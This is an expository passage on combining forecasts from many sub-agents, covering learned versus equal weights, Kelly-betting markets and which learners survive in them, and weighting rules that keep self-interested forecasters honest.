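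In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) looked for the best way to divide five forecasts among five language models, using 113 forecasting questions. They scored the combinations on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Grok 4 had only the third-best score by itself, but excluding it lowered the best achievable score by about 1.7 points. Excluding GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because each could replace the other. The researchers chose the combinations using the test questions themselves, so the sizes of these effects are rough. But a rule that weighted each model by its own accuracy would have undervalued Grok 4.

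A long record is also of little use if skill doesn't last. In the hard-drive test, past scores predicted the next leader poorly, and equal weights captured most of the gain. In the bookmaker tests, which ran for thousands of matches, learned weights beat equal ones, but by very little per match. Learned weights are most likely to help when a few sub-agents are much better than the rest and stay that way for longer than it takes to identify them, as happened with forecasts of US deaths.

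### Compromises between learned and equal weights

An agent doesn't have to choose between the two. It can move its weights only part of the way from equal towards the learned values, which statisticians call shrinkage:

new wᵢ = λ × (learned wᵢ) + (1 − λ) ÷ n.

With λ = 0 the weights are equal, and with λ = 1 they are fully learned. For G and H with a record of 20 forecasts, the best λ is about 0.15 if their error variances are 1 and 1.2, but close to 1 if they are 1 and 4. The agent can't know which case it is in, but λ = 0.5 is fairly safe in both. In the first case it gives an error variance of 0.553, compared with 0.550 for equal weights and 0.57 for learned ones. In the second it gives about 0.93, much closer to the 0.83 for learned weights than to the 1.25 for equal ones.

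Fixed share applies the same formula after every outcome, with λ = 1 − α. But it then applies the next update to the shrunken weights, so a sub-agent with a steady lead can still hold nearly all the weight. Storing the learned weights separately and shrinking only a copy for the forecast puts a firmer limit on how far the forecast weights can move from equality.

Another compromise is to cap the largest weight. After the failures on US cases, Ray and colleagues recalculated their past forecasts with several caps. For cases, a cap of 0.2 or 0.3 worked best and improved the average score a lot, mostly near the peaks of waves. For deaths, a cap of 0.3 or more made little difference, because the learned weights were rarely that large. A cap of 0.1, which forces equal weights on the ten chosen forecasters, didn't help for either. The Hub adopted a cap of 0.3 in January 2022. They had chosen it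 using the same waves that caused the failures, so the recalculated scores aren't an independent test of it.

An agent can also use the record only to decide whom to include. *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* (2026) describes a method that measures how much each expert's past forecasts improved the crowd's forecasts. It drops the experts who made the crowd worse, then weights the others either equally or in proportion to their contributions. Unlike a score for individual accuracy, this measure can credit an expert for correcting the others' mistakes.

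Short records need more shrinkage than long ones. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), which studies people in forecasting tournaments, multiplies each person's accuracy in the previous season by a measure of how much they took part. Someone who did well on a handful of questions therefore counts for less than someone who did equally well on many. The paper also notes that when the group's forecast is a median, some weak forecasts already have little influence, so removing them helps less.

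Finally, the agent can use outcomes to choose between learned and equal weights, by combining a learned pool and an equal-weight pool with Waxman and colleagues' hybrid. The hybrid's total loss exceeds that of the better pool by at most 0.69 nats, which over 1,000 forecasts averages at most 0.0007 nats per forecast.

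## Weights as wealth: which sub-agents survive and which vanish

All the rules so far need somebody to score the sub-agents and reset their weights, but a betting market does not. Each sub-agent starts with some money and bets against the others on every outcome, and its weight is its share of total wealth. The weights therefore depend on both how well the sub-agents forecast and how they bet.

### Kelly betting and Bayes' rule

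Suppose A and B have £50 each. Every day they can buy rain tickets, which pay £1 if the day is wet, and dry tickets, which pay £1 if it is dry. A rain ticket costs m and a dry ticket costs 1 − m, since one of each always pays £1 in total. If rain tickets cost 60p, A expects the most profit from spending all its money on them, but the first dry day would then leave it with nothing. Even if it rains on 80% of days, A's chance of lasting ten days is only 11%.

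Kelly betting, named after a 1956 paper by John Kelly, maximises the expected logarithm of wealth instead. Suppose a trader with wealth w spends a fraction a of it on rain tickets and the rest on dry tickets. It ends the day with wa/m if it rains and w(1 − a)/(1 − m) if it doesn't. If the trader gives rain a probability of p, its expected log wealth is

p ln a + (1 − p) ln(1 − a) + terms that don't depend on a.

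The part that depends on a is minus the expected log loss from forecasting a. Log loss is strictly proper, so the best choice is a = p, whatever the tickets cost. A Kelly bettor therefore divides its money in proportion to its probabilities.

A spends £40 on rain and £10 on dry weather, while B spends £20 and £30. Together they spend £60 of their £100 on rain, so a rain ticket costs 60p, which matches the linear pool's forecast of 0.6. If it rains, the holders of rain tickets share the £100, so A ends with £66.67 and B with £33.33. If it is dry, A ends with £25 and B with £75. These shares are the weights Bayes' rule would give.

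The same holds for any number of traders and outcomes. The traders spend a total of w₁p₁(x) + … + wₙpₙ(x) on outcome x, so its price is the linear pool p(x). If x occurs, trader i's wealth becomes wᵢpᵢ(x) ÷ p(x), the same update as Bayes' rule. The Bayesian guarantee therefore also applies to the market price.

Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock simulated a market of 100 Kelly bettors who started with equal wealth and fixed, randomly chosen beliefs. After an event happened in 10 of 15 trials, the distribution of wealth across beliefs closely matched the posterior of a Bayesian who started with a uniform prior. The price followed the observed frequency even though no trader's beliefs changed. The model assumes that traders ignore their own effect on the price, which is more realistic for a hundred small traders than for two large ones.

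### Betting less than the full amount

Many gamblers bet only a fraction λ of the Kelly stake, usually to reduce risk. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this "fractional Kelly" betting is the same as full Kelly betting with the belief

λ × (own probability) + (1 − λ) × (market price).

A timid bettor thus partly defers to the market, which is often wise. In an online contest called ProbabilitySports, the unweighted average forecast beat 99.7% of participants.

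If all the traders use the same λ, the price is still the linear pool, but wealth changes more slowly:

new wᵢ = wᵢ × (1 − λ + λrᵢ).

As before, rᵢ is the trader's probability for the outcome divided by the pool's. This is the Soft-Bayes rule with λ as its learning rate. At λ = 0.5, a wet day raises A's share from 0.5 to 0.583 instead of 0.667.

The order of the days now matters too, because recent weather counts slightly more than older weather. At λ = 0.5, a wet day followed by a dry one leaves A with a share of 0.451, and a dry day followed by a wet one leaves it with 0.460. Full Kelly betting leaves A with 0.400 in either order. In a simulation with 100 traders at λ = 0.2, the price closely followed a frequency of past outcomes in which each outcome lost 4% of its influence per round, so an outcome 17 rounds old counted half as much as a new one. Beygelzimer and colleagues chose the 4%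 by hand to fit the price.

If the traders use different fractions, each one's influence on the price is proportional to λᵢwᵢ. For example, if A has £80 and bets at λ = 0.2, while B has £20 and bets at λ = 1, the price of rain is 0.58. Weighting by wealth alone would give 0.72.

A trader can also learn its own fraction by treating itself and the market as two sub-agents with starting weights of one half. The market sub-agent always follows the market price, so it never gains or loses, and the trader can never lose more than half its starting wealth.

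### Other preferences and other ways of settling bets

The linear pool comes from the traders' logarithmic utility. *Isoelastic Agents and Wealth Updates in Machine Learning Markets* (Storkey, Millin and Geras, 2012) derives the price for other utilities. With exponential utility, the size of a trader's bets relative to the others' doesn't depend on its wealth, and the price is a geometric pool with equal weights, so winning doesn't increase a trader's influence. A family of "isoelastic" utilities lies between these cases, and with them wealth does affect influence. The more cautious of these traders produce prices that favour outcomes on which they agree.

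Storkey and colleagues also show that the market's weights depend on the timing of the bets. If the traders settle each bet before making the next, Kelly bettors' wealth follows Bayes' rule. Suppose instead that A and B each divide their £50 equally over ten days, six of them wet, and settle all the bets together. A stakes £5 on each day and gets back £6.67 for a wet one and £2.50 for a dry one, or £50 in total. B also ends with £50, so the weights stay equal, which matches the stacking weights. Daily settlement would have left A with £44. Each batch multiplies a trader's wealth by the trader's average ratio rᵢ, and repeating the batch many times leads to the stacking weights.

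*Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (Beuoy, 2026) uses the bettors' bankrolls to rate forecasts that change before the outcome is known, such as a team's chance of winning during a game. In one example, Bob and Alice forecast a basketball game at the start of each quarter.

| Quarter | Bob's forecast of a home win | Alice's forecast of a home win |
|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 50% |
| Second | 50% | 50% |
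| Third | 50% | 80% |
| Fourth | 80% | 80% |

Alice and Bob have the same average log loss and Brier score because they gave the same four numbers in a different order. But if each starts with $50 and they bet against each other every quarter, Alice ends with $59.45 and Bob with $40.55, whoever wins the game. Bob lost money both times he disagreed with Alice and then moved to her forecast.

In simulated matches, Beuoy compared a correct model with one that overreacted to the latest points. The correct model ended with the larger bankroll in 96% of matches, but had the better average log loss in only 73%. When the rival model instead had the wrong chance of winning a point, log loss picked out the correct model more often than bankrolls did in some single matches. Over a series of 50 matches, with the bankrolls carried forward, betting did at least as well as the other scores in 108 of 110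 cases. In all these simulations one of the two models was exactly right, which is the case that suits Bayes' rule best.

### Survival depends on total regret

Because A and B never learn, the one with the lower relative entropy eventually holds nearly all the wealth in a market of full Kelly bettors. Real sub-agents usually do learn, and Easley and colleagues study which kinds of learner keep their wealth. A sub-agent survives if its share of wealth stays above some positive level, vanishes if its share goes to zero, and dominates if its share goes to one.

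Let Rᵢ be sub-agent i's regret against the best fixed forecast in hindsight, such as 0.6 after a run with 60% wet days. For any two Kelly bettors i and j, after any number of rounds,

ln(wealth of i ÷ wealth of j) = Rⱼ − Rᵢ + a constant set by their starting wealth.

The best fixed forecast cancels because both regrets are measured against it. A sub-agent therefore survives if and only if its regret stays within a constant of every other sub-agent's.

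This is a much harder test than low regret. Online learning theorists call a learner "no-regret" if its average regret per round goes to zero, but its wealth depends on its total regret. The table compares several learners with a trader who knew the true probabilities from the start and began with the same wealth.

| Learner's extra regret after T rounds | Extra regret per round at T = 10,000 | Wealth relative to the informed trader's |
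|---|---|---|
| ln 3 | 0.0001 | 1/3 |
| ½ ln T | 0.0005 | 1/100 |
| ln T | 0.0009 | 1/10,000 |
| √T | 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |

Only the first learner survives. The last one forecasts almost as well as the informed trader, trailing by an average of a hundredth of a nat, but it has almost no money left. If two learners' regrets are ln T and 2 ln T, the second vanishes, even though both regrets are logarithmic.

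Wealth compounds, so small losses multiply. Easley and colleagues note that when each round's payoff is instead added to the last, a slow learner may keep earning something indefinitely.

### Bayesians who include the truth

A Bayesian sub-agent with a finite list of models is itself a small composite agent. Its wealth is the same as if it had divided its money among the models at the start and let each one bet. If the true model has a prior weight of 1/3, the Bayesian therefore always has at least a third of the wealth of an informed trader who started with the same amount. Its regret exceeds the informed trader's by at most ln 3, so it survives even against that trader. It also drives out every rival whose regret keeps growing relative to the informed trader's.

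Easley and colleagues simulated this with two outcomes whose true probabilities were 0.7 and 0.3. A Bayesian and a no-regret learner considered the same three models, which gave the first outcome probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The no-regret learner used UCB, an algorithm that follows one option at a time and keeps testing those it is unsure about. The Bayesian drove the UCB learner out of the market, even though both considered the correct model.

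Two Bayesians share the wealth forever if both include the true model. In another simulation, one Bayesian considered those three models, while its rival also considered a fourth, in which the probability was 0.5. Each spread its prior evenly, so the true model started with a weight of 1/3 for the first trader and 1/4 for the second. Once the wrong models have lost their money, the ratio of the two traders' wealth settles at 1/3 to 1/4. The first keeps about 57% and the second 43%, although they now make the same forecasts. When two UCB learners competed using these two lists of models, the one with the shorter list had an advantage only at first, because their choices continued to vary at random.

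### The cost of flexibility

A sub-agent that can't list the possible models may spread its prior over every chance of rain from 0 to 1. It will learn the true chance, but its regret grows like ½ ln T, so it vanishes when competing with a Bayesian whose finite list of models includes the true one.

A still more flexible sub-agent might learn separate chances of rain for days that follow wet days and days that follow dry ones. It has two parameters to learn, so its regret grows like ln T. If the days are independent, its wealth relative to the simpler learner's falls towards zero like 1/√T. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) proves a general result of this kind. Other things being equal, the market favours Bayesians whose priors include the truth, and among those it favours the ones with fewer parameters.

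The simpler learner keeps its weight in the long run only if it can represent the truth. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.7 after a wet day and 0.45 after a dry one, so that 60% of all days are wet. The simpler learner settles on 0.6 and loses 0.031 nats a day by ignoring yesterday's weather. The flexible learner has an extra loss of ½ ln T after T days, leaving out constants, which is larger than the simpler learner's accumulated loss for about the first 70 days. The simpler learner leads during that time, and then its weight falls toward zero.

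Luck also produces early leaders. According to *Non-Equilibrium Economics* (2026), successful bold bets can make some traders temporarily very rich, because wealth multiplies. The wealth-weighted price may then be far from the plain average of the traders' beliefs. If the traders never stop disagreeing, these swings continue indefinitely.

### Bayesians who leave out the truth

If a Bayesian's list of models leaves out the true one, the Bayesian settles on the nearest model and loses a fixed amount per round on average. The Bayesian therefore vanishes in competition with any no-regret learner, even if the Bayesian's error is tiny. For example, if it rains on 60% of days, a rival that forecasts from its count of wet days drives out a Bayesian that considers only the forecasts of A and B.

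This can take a long time if the error is small. Let ε be the difference between the true chance of rain and the nearest model's. The Bayesian loses at least 2ε² nats a round once it has settled on that model. It typically keeps more than half the wealth until this accumulated loss exceeds its rival's regret. Easley and colleagues derive upper limits on the order of magnitude of this survival time. The last two columns give examples for a loss of exactly 2ε², ignoring a small constant.

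| Rival's regret after t rounds | Survival time is at most of order | Rounds if ε = 0.1 | Rounds if ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (1 nat) | 1/ε² | 50 | 5,000 |
| ln t | 1/ε³ | 280 | 55,000 |
| √t | 1/ε⁴ | 2,500 | 25 million |

A Bayesian with a slightly wrong model can therefore beat a slow learner for longer than most composite agents will run. Easley and colleagues simulated a million rounds, again with true probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The Bayesian's models gave the first outcome probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3. A UCB learner had the same models, except that 0.7 replaced 0.8. The Bayesian held at least half the wealth for about half of the first 10,000 rounds, because it settled quickly on 0.8 while the UCB learner was still testing wrong models. In the second half of the run, the UCB learner held almost all the wealth almost all the time. But the comparison favoured the UCB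 learner, since only its models included the true probability.

### Small errors in updating

A sub-agent that lists the true model can still fail to learn it if it misapplies Bayes' rule. Easley and colleagues consider a learner that slightly misjudges how much weight to give new evidence relative to old. In each round it multiplies the new evidence by 1 + η and the accumulated log odds by 1 − η, or the reverse, with equal probability. The errors average to zero, but the learner never settles on the true model, and its regret grows in proportion to time.

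This happens because the errors multiply. One error in each direction multiplies the influence of old evidence by (1 − η)(1 + η) = 1 − η², which is always below one, so the errors act like an unintended forgetting factor. At η = 0.1, old evidence typically loses half its influence in about 140 rounds.

How much this matters depends on how different the models are. If A is right, the evidence for A over B averages 0.335 nats a day, so 140 days provide about 47 nats, and a little forgetting does hardly any harm. If the choice is instead between 0.60 and 0.62, and 0.60 is right, 140 days provide only about 0.12 nats, and the learner forgets the evidence faster than it can use it. By the theorem, the noisy learner eventually loses to any rival that converges on the truth, but in the first case that could take an extremely long time.

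### Making a Bayesian more robust

Easley and colleagues propose two repairs. The first is for a world that switches between models on the Bayesian's list. After the update in round t, the sub-agent adds 1/t² to every weight and rescales. This is fixed share with a sharing rate that falls roughly as 1/t². The additions shrink so quickly that, with high probability, regret stays below a constant if nothing changes. For a fixed number of switches, regret grows only logarithmically with time. In the earlier example, where the climate changes after 100 days, B's weight would be about 0.0001 at the change instead of 3 × 10⁻¹⁵, and B would catch up in about 24 days instead of 88.

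The second repair is for a Bayesian whose list may not include the truth. The sub-agent runs a no-regret learner alongside its Bayesian forecasts and switches to it permanently if the forecasts fall too far behind. The threshold for switching grows slightly faster than √t, so that bad luck rarely triggers the switch when the Bayesian is right. If the truth is on the list, expected regret stays below a constant. Otherwise, regret is roughly of order √T at worst.

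The threshold can delay switching for a long time, though. Suppose the Bayesian considers A and B, it rains on 60% of days, and the sub-agent plans for 100,000 days. It would switch only after about 26,000 days, when it was about 2,100 nats behind. Waxman and colleagues' hybrid would never be more than 0.69 nats behind the better of the two forecasts. It would also keep regret below a constant if the Bayesian's list included the truth.

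### When accurate traders win

Economists have long argued that markets reward accuracy. In 1964, Paul Cootner argued that people who consistently forecast share prices better than others would accumulate wealth, giving their forecasts more and more weight. Blume and Easley (2007) quote him in *Market Competition and Selection* and call this the market selection hypothesis. Later research has worked out when it holds.

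In their own 1992 model, all traders save the same share of their wealth, and those who maximise expected log wealth eventually own everything. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, points out that if nobody bets this way, the winners aren't necessarily the most accurate forecasters, because a trader's wealth depends on its bets, which may not match its beliefs. Suppose it rains on 60% of days, and a trader who knows this likes risk and always puts 90% of its money on rain. Its bets have a relative entropy of 0.311 to the truth, compared with B's 0.081, so B drives it out.

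Expected returns can mislead for the same reason. In a 1990 model by DeLong and colleagues, traders with wrong beliefs earned higher expected returns than rational traders because they took more risk. Blume and Easley reply that expected returns don't determine who survives. The trader who spends everything on 60p rain tickets also has a high expected return, but loses all their money on the first dry day.

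Sandroni then let traders choose how much to save in an economy with complete markets, where they could bet on every possible outcome. Among equally patient traders, if some have correct beliefs, only those whose beliefs are or become correct survive. In 2006, Blume and Easley extended this result to all economies with complete markets and bounded total resources. In these economies, a trader's attitude to risk doesn't affect whether it survives.

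To see why, suppose two traders have different fixed beliefs about the chance of rain. Each is certain that, over an infinite future, the share of wet days will match its own belief. Each would therefore trade everything it owns in the futures the other expects for more in the futures it expects itself, and complete markets let them do this. The trader whose belief is correct then ends up with all the wealth.

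Patience matters as much as accuracy. When traders have fixed beliefs and each day is independent of the others, the survivor is the one with the highest value of

ln(discount factor) − (relative entropy to the truth).

A discount factor of 0.9 means that a trader values consumption tomorrow at 90% of consumption today. With logarithmic utility, a trader saves a fraction of its wealth equal to its discount factor. Suppose it rains on 60% of days. Trader A forecasts 0.6 and has a discount factor of 0.90, while trader B forecasts badly but has a discount factor of 0.99. A scores −0.105 and B scores −0.091, so B wins. B loses 0.081 nats a day through bad forecasts, but A loses 0.095 nats a day more than B through spending. In a composite agent, any use of wealth other than betting on forecasts would have the same effect as low savings.

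If markets are incomplete, accurate traders can vanish even when all traders are equally patient. Blume and Easley describe traders whose irrational optimism about an asset pushes up its price. Accurate traders then find it a poor investment, so they save less and consume more now. That choice is optimal by their own standards, but they eventually vanish. In another paper, Blume and Easley showed that the survival conditions in the early work were necessary but not sufficient, so a trader who meets them can still vanish.

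### Timid traders on both sides of the truth

Fractional Kelly betting can let inaccurate traders survive together. Bottazzi and Giachini (2016), in *Far from the Madding Crowd*, studied two such traders with fixed beliefs who bet the same fraction of the Kelly stake. If both beliefs are too high or both too low, the trader nearer the truth dominates. But if one is too high and the other too low, and the fraction is small enough, neither ever vanishes.

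With rain on 60% of days, A and B both survive if they bet less than about 95% of the Kelly stake. The table gives the average daily change in the log of A's wealth relative to B's.

| A's share of wealth | Price of rain | Full Kelly | Half Kelly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.024 | +0.040 |
| 0.50 | 0.6 | −0.024 | −0.002 |
| 0.75 | 0.7 | −0.024 | −0.049 |

At half Kelly, whichever trader is much richer tends to lose money to the other. If A owns nearly everything, the price is close to 0.8, and B bets as if its belief were about halfway between its own 0.4 and the price. That is 0.6, the true probability. Half Kelly betting therefore preserves a useful mixture of traders that full Kelly betting would destroy. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* makes the corresponding criticism of standard market models, in which the market selects the most accurate trader and so loses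 the accuracy it could have gained from balancing opposite biases. It shows that this balancing can last if some traders let the market consensus influence their beliefs.

When both traders survive, the price keeps moving between their beliefs instead of settling on the truth. Simulations by Kets and colleagues in 2014 had suggested that its long-run average equals the true probability. Bottazzi and Giachini repeated the simulations and found that it generally doesn't. They attribute the earlier result to confidence intervals that were too wide because successive prices are strongly correlated.

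The bias can be large. In one example the true probability is 0.2, the traders believe 0.1 and 0.32, and they bet 96% of the Kelly stake. The average price is 0.319, which is further from the truth than the belief of 0.1 but closer than either belief in relative entropy. Bottazzi and Giachini prove that the average price is always closer in relative entropy when both traders survive. As the fraction of the Kelly stake approaches zero, the average price approaches the truth and the fluctuations disappear. But the bias is small only if traders are much more cautious than people usually are in experiments, and it is larger at the half and quarter Kelly stakes that Bottazzi and Giachini consider realistic.

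With more traders, only the nearest one on each side of the truth can survive when the fraction is high. As the fraction falls, less accurate traders survive too, and when it is close to zero, all of them do.

Bottazzi and Giachini also tried a trader who copies the market, using the last price as its belief. In their calculations, such a trader makes money if it is too small to affect the price, but a large one seriously distorts the price. If one of two traders copies the price and the other has a fixed belief, each new price lies between the last price and that belief. The price therefore moves steadily to the fixed belief, even if the copier knew the true probability at the start.

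## Sub-agents that seek weight, and what weight should control

Every rule so far uses the sub-agents' forecasts as reported, but a sub-agent that wants weight may get more of it by reporting something it doesn't believe. Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, give the example of pollsters, who can lose business if a public rating of their accuracy is low. They also describe a "wet bias" among weather forecasters, who may report a 5% chance of rain as 25% because people don't like to be surprised by rain.

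### Exaggerating to gain weight

Suppose a composite agent updates its weights by Bayes' rule, and nearly all its sub-agents give rain a probability of 0.5. One sub-agent believes the chance is 0.6, but its weight is too small to move the pool. Each day its weight changes by a factor equal to the probability it reported for what happened, divided by 0.5. If it reports honestly, it expects this factor to average

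0.6 × (0.6 ÷ 0.5) + 0.4 × (0.4 ÷ 0.5) = 1.04.

If it reports that rain is certain, it expects an average of

0.6 × (1 ÷ 0.5) + 0.4 × (0 ÷ 0.5) = 1.20.

A sub-agent that wants the highest expected weight should therefore claim certainty, although its first mistake will reduce its weight to zero. By its own beliefs, it has a 0.6% chance of still having any weight after ten days.

The result changes if the sub-agent values the logarithm of its weight. Since it can't move the pool, it is like a Kelly bettor facing fixed prices, so it does best by reporting its honest probability, 0.6. It expects this to add about 0.020 nats a day to its log weight, whereas claiming certainty would make its expected log weight minus infinity.

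A larger sub-agent also has to consider that its report moves the pool. The table shows how the best report depends on what a sub-agent wants when it believes 0.6 and all the others report 0.5.

| Its current weight | Highest expected weight | Highest expected log weight | Highest expected log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
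| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

A sub-agent with little weight gains by gambling because it has little to lose, but one with a large weight moves its reports towards everyone else's because it can gain little more.

The sub-agent in the last column, which wants to maximize the log odds of its weight, is honest at every size. Bayes' rule multiplies a sub-agent's odds against the rest by its own reported probability divided by the others' pooled probability, and the sub-agent can't influence the second number. Bayarri and Degroot (1989), in *Optimal Reporting of Predictions*, studied this problem for experts who report to a decision-maker, and identified the only utility functions for which honesty is always optimal. Log odds would be a strange thing to want, though, because a sub-agent with this preference would value a rise in weight from 0.5 to 0.9 as much as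 a rise from 0.9 to 0.988.

Giving all the weight to the sub-agent with the best record makes the problem worse. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest on one event with a true probability of 0.5. Alice correctly forecasts 0.5, Bob says 0.9 and Charlie says 0.1. Alice can't win, because Bob beats her if the event happens and Charlie beats her if it doesn't. She could raise her chance of winning from zero to one half by reporting 0 or 1. The winner of a 2017 forecasting contest on the website Kaggle admitted to skewing their predictions.

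Such distortions can persist even in a long contest. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024) shows that a forecaster who is far ahead has the opposite incentive, because it can protect its lead by reporting less extreme probabilities than it believes. In equilibrium, its reports stay some minimum distance from its beliefs.

### Why a proper loss may not be enough

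Roughgarden and Schrijvers consider sub-agents that want a high weight before rescaling. A rule multiplies this weight by some function of the report and the outcome, so the sub-agent chooses its report to maximise the function's expected value. Honesty is therefore always best if and only if the function is a proper score. The factor 1 − η × (squared error) is a proper score. With this factor, honesty is still best if sub-agents collude to raise their total weight, because each one's expected weight depends only on its own report.

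Multiplying each sub-agent's weight by 1 − η × (absolute error) fails because a sub-agent that seeks weight will round its belief to 0 or 1 when it reports. If one sub-agent believes an event has probability 0.49 and another is certain it will happen, the first reports 0 and the second reports 1. Their average belief is 0.745, but their average report is 0.5.

This can increase the losses of an agent that must name one outcome each round and is scored by absolute error. With honest sub-agents, the standard weighted-majority rule loses at most about twice as much as the best one in the long run. With selfish sub-agents, it can lose four times as much as the best one would have lost by reporting its beliefs. Roughgarden and Schrijvers found an honest rule that limits the factor to 2 + √2 ≈ 3.41, and proved that no honest rule of this kind can reduce it to 2. They also proved that, under mild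 conditions, randomising can't reduce the regret per round to zero.

*On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* (2024) points out that Hedge fails the test even with squared error. Hedge multiplies a sub-agent's weight by exp(−η × squared error), and the exponential of a proper loss isn't generally a proper score. In the example, the small sub-agent believes 0.6, but its best report is 0.68 at a learning rate of 1 and 0.605 at a rate of 0.1.

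In *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (2020), Freeman, Pennock and colleagues argue that a sub-agent should care about its share of the total weight rather than its weight before rescaling, because doubling everyone's weight changes nobody's influence. If sub-agents care about their share, even the factor 1 − η × (squared error) no longer makes honest reporting the best choice. Suppose two of three equally weighted sub-agents report no chance of rain, while the third believes the chance is 0.5. If it rains, the other two lose a lot of weight and the total shrinks, so each unit of the third sub-agent's weight gives it a larger share. Its score therefore matters more to it when it rains, and it does best to report a slightly higher chance than it believes. At η = 0.5 its best report is about 0.53, although this raises its expected share by only 0.0002.

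### An honest rule

Freeman and colleagues solved the problem by treating weights as stakes in a bet. In their rule, the Weighted-Score Update, the composite agent does three things after each outcome:

1. It scores every sub-agent with a strictly proper loss between 0 and 1, such as squared error. Call the losses ℓᵢ.
2. It calculates the weighted average loss, L = w₁ℓ₁ + … + wₙℓₙ.
3. It sets new wᵢ = wᵢ × [1 − η(ℓᵢ − L)], with η no larger than 1/2.

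The new weights sum to one without rescaling, because the weight gained by sub-agents that beat the average equals the weight lost by the others. With equal weights, A's squared error on a wet day is 0.16 below the average and B's is 0.16 above it. At η = 0.5, A's weight rises to 0.5 × (1 + 0.5 × 0.16) = 0.54 and B's falls to 0.46.

The proof of honesty takes one line. The average L includes the sub-agent's own loss, multiplied by its weight, so its new weight is

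−ηwᵢ(1 − wᵢ)ℓᵢ + terms it can't influence.

A sub-agent maximises its expected weight by minimising its expected loss. If the loss is strictly proper, reporting its beliefs honestly is the best way to do that.

Soft-Bayes has a similar form but uses the ratio rᵢ where the Weighted-Score Update uses a proper loss. At η = 0.5, Soft-Bayes would multiply the small sub-agent's expected weight by 1.02 if the sub-agent reports honestly and by 1.10 if it claims certainty. Under the Weighted-Score Update, the factors are 1.005 and 0.925.

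Those figures also show that the honest rule is slow. If the small sub-agent is right about the 0.6, its weight typically takes about 1,200 days to grow a hundredfold, compared with 230 under Bayes' rule.

The regret bound has the same form as Hedge's. The best sub-agent's final weight is 1/n multiplied by all its factors, and can't exceed one. Taking logarithms and using ln(1 − z) ≥ −z − z² for z ≤ 1/2 gives a regret of at most (ln n)/η + ηT. Choosing the best η makes this 2√(T ln n). For ten sub-agents and 1,000 rounds, this bound is 96, compared with 34 from the finer analysis of Hedge.

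Freeman and colleagues tested the rule on forecasts of American football games from a contest run by the website FiveThirtyEight. Each season had 267 games, and in 2018–19, 302 people forecast all of them. The honest rule had almost the same regret as the standard rule with the factor 1 − η × (squared error), while Hedge did better than both. All the rules received the same forecasts, so the test measures the performance lost by using the honest rule, but not the benefit of encouraging honest forecasts. If people had known that Hedge was setting their weights, they might have forecast differently.

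An honest rule of a very different kind may be hard to find. *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* reports that, within one class of rules that update the weights directly, every honest rule is equivalent to a bet of this type, in which the total weight stays constant and no sub-agent's weight can fall below zero.

### Sub-agents that plan ahead

The Weighted-Score Update guarantees honesty only when a sub-agent cares solely about its weight in the next round. A sub-agent that looks further ahead can sometimes gain by misreporting, because its report affects the stakes in later bets. Freeman and colleagues found only negligible gains in their examples.

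An alternative is the Event Lotteries mechanism of Witkowski and colleagues, which awards one point per event by lottery. Forecasters with better scores for the event have a higher chance of getting the point, and whoever has the most points wins. A forecaster can improve its chance of winning only by raising its chance of getting each point, so it has no reason to gamble or to protect a lead.

The randomness makes this mechanism slow. Frongillo and colleagues showed that with n forecasters, it needs a number of events proportional to n ln n to pick a nearly optimal forecaster, whereas a number proportional to ln n is enough if everyone is honest. They recommend accepting approximate honesty. Under certain conditions, for a family of standard learning rules that includes Hedge, any report far from a sub-agent's belief is worse for it than some other report, whatever the other sub-agents do.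 This holds even for sub-agents that care about distant rounds. The regret relative to the best sub-agent's true beliefs is of order √T. A low learning rate helps because a single report then has less effect on the weights, as the reports of 0.68 and 0.605 above illustrate.

Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, found the first rule that combines exact honesty for far-sighted sub-agents with a regret per round that goes to zero. Before each forecast, the composite agent holds a new lottery for every past event:

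1. It draws one sub-agent at random.
2. It gives that sub-agent a penalty point with probability ½ + ¼ × (the sub-agent's loss on the event).
3. After going through all the events, it follows the sub-agent with the fewest penalty points.

If the past event was a wet day, A's chance of a penalty when drawn is 0.51 and B's is 0.59. Each lottery therefore gives little information, and only about one sub-agent. The regret is of order √(Tn) ln T, compared with √(T ln n) for ordinary learning. With 1,000 sub-agents, √n is 12 times √(ln n), and the extra factor of ln T widens the gap further.

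The proof also assumes that each sub-agent regards different rounds as independent, both in their outcomes and in the other sub-agents' reports. A sub-agent that is still learning how often it rains doesn't believe this, because it treats today's weather as evidence about tomorrow's. Komiyama and colleagues' proof therefore covers A and B, which never change their minds, but not the learners that did well in the markets of the previous section.

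### Copies

A sub-agent can also gain influence without misreporting anything if it can enter more than once. Suppose B adds eight copies of itself and the composite agent gives all ten sub-agents equal weights. B and its copies then hold 0.9 of the weight, and the forecast falls from 0.6 to 0.44.

How long copying matters depends on the rule for setting weights. Under Bayes' rule, copying changes only the starting weights. If A is right that it rains on 80% of days, its weight catches up with the combined weight of the other nine sub-agents in about a week, and the limit on the composite agent's regret against A rises from 0.69 nats to 2.3. If the weights stay equal, the forecast stays at 0.44 and the extra loss is 0.27 nats a day, three times what it was without the copies. Fixed share gives nine tenths of the shared weight to B and its copies after every round. Copying has no effect under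 stacking or in a geometric pool where copies divide the original's weight.

The natural way to keep sub-agents from gaining weight through copies is to give starting weight to each independent source and let the source divide its share among them. A market does this automatically, since a trader who splits into nine has to split the money too. Inside a program, somebody has to decide which sub-agents count as copies, and that can be hard when they differ slightly.

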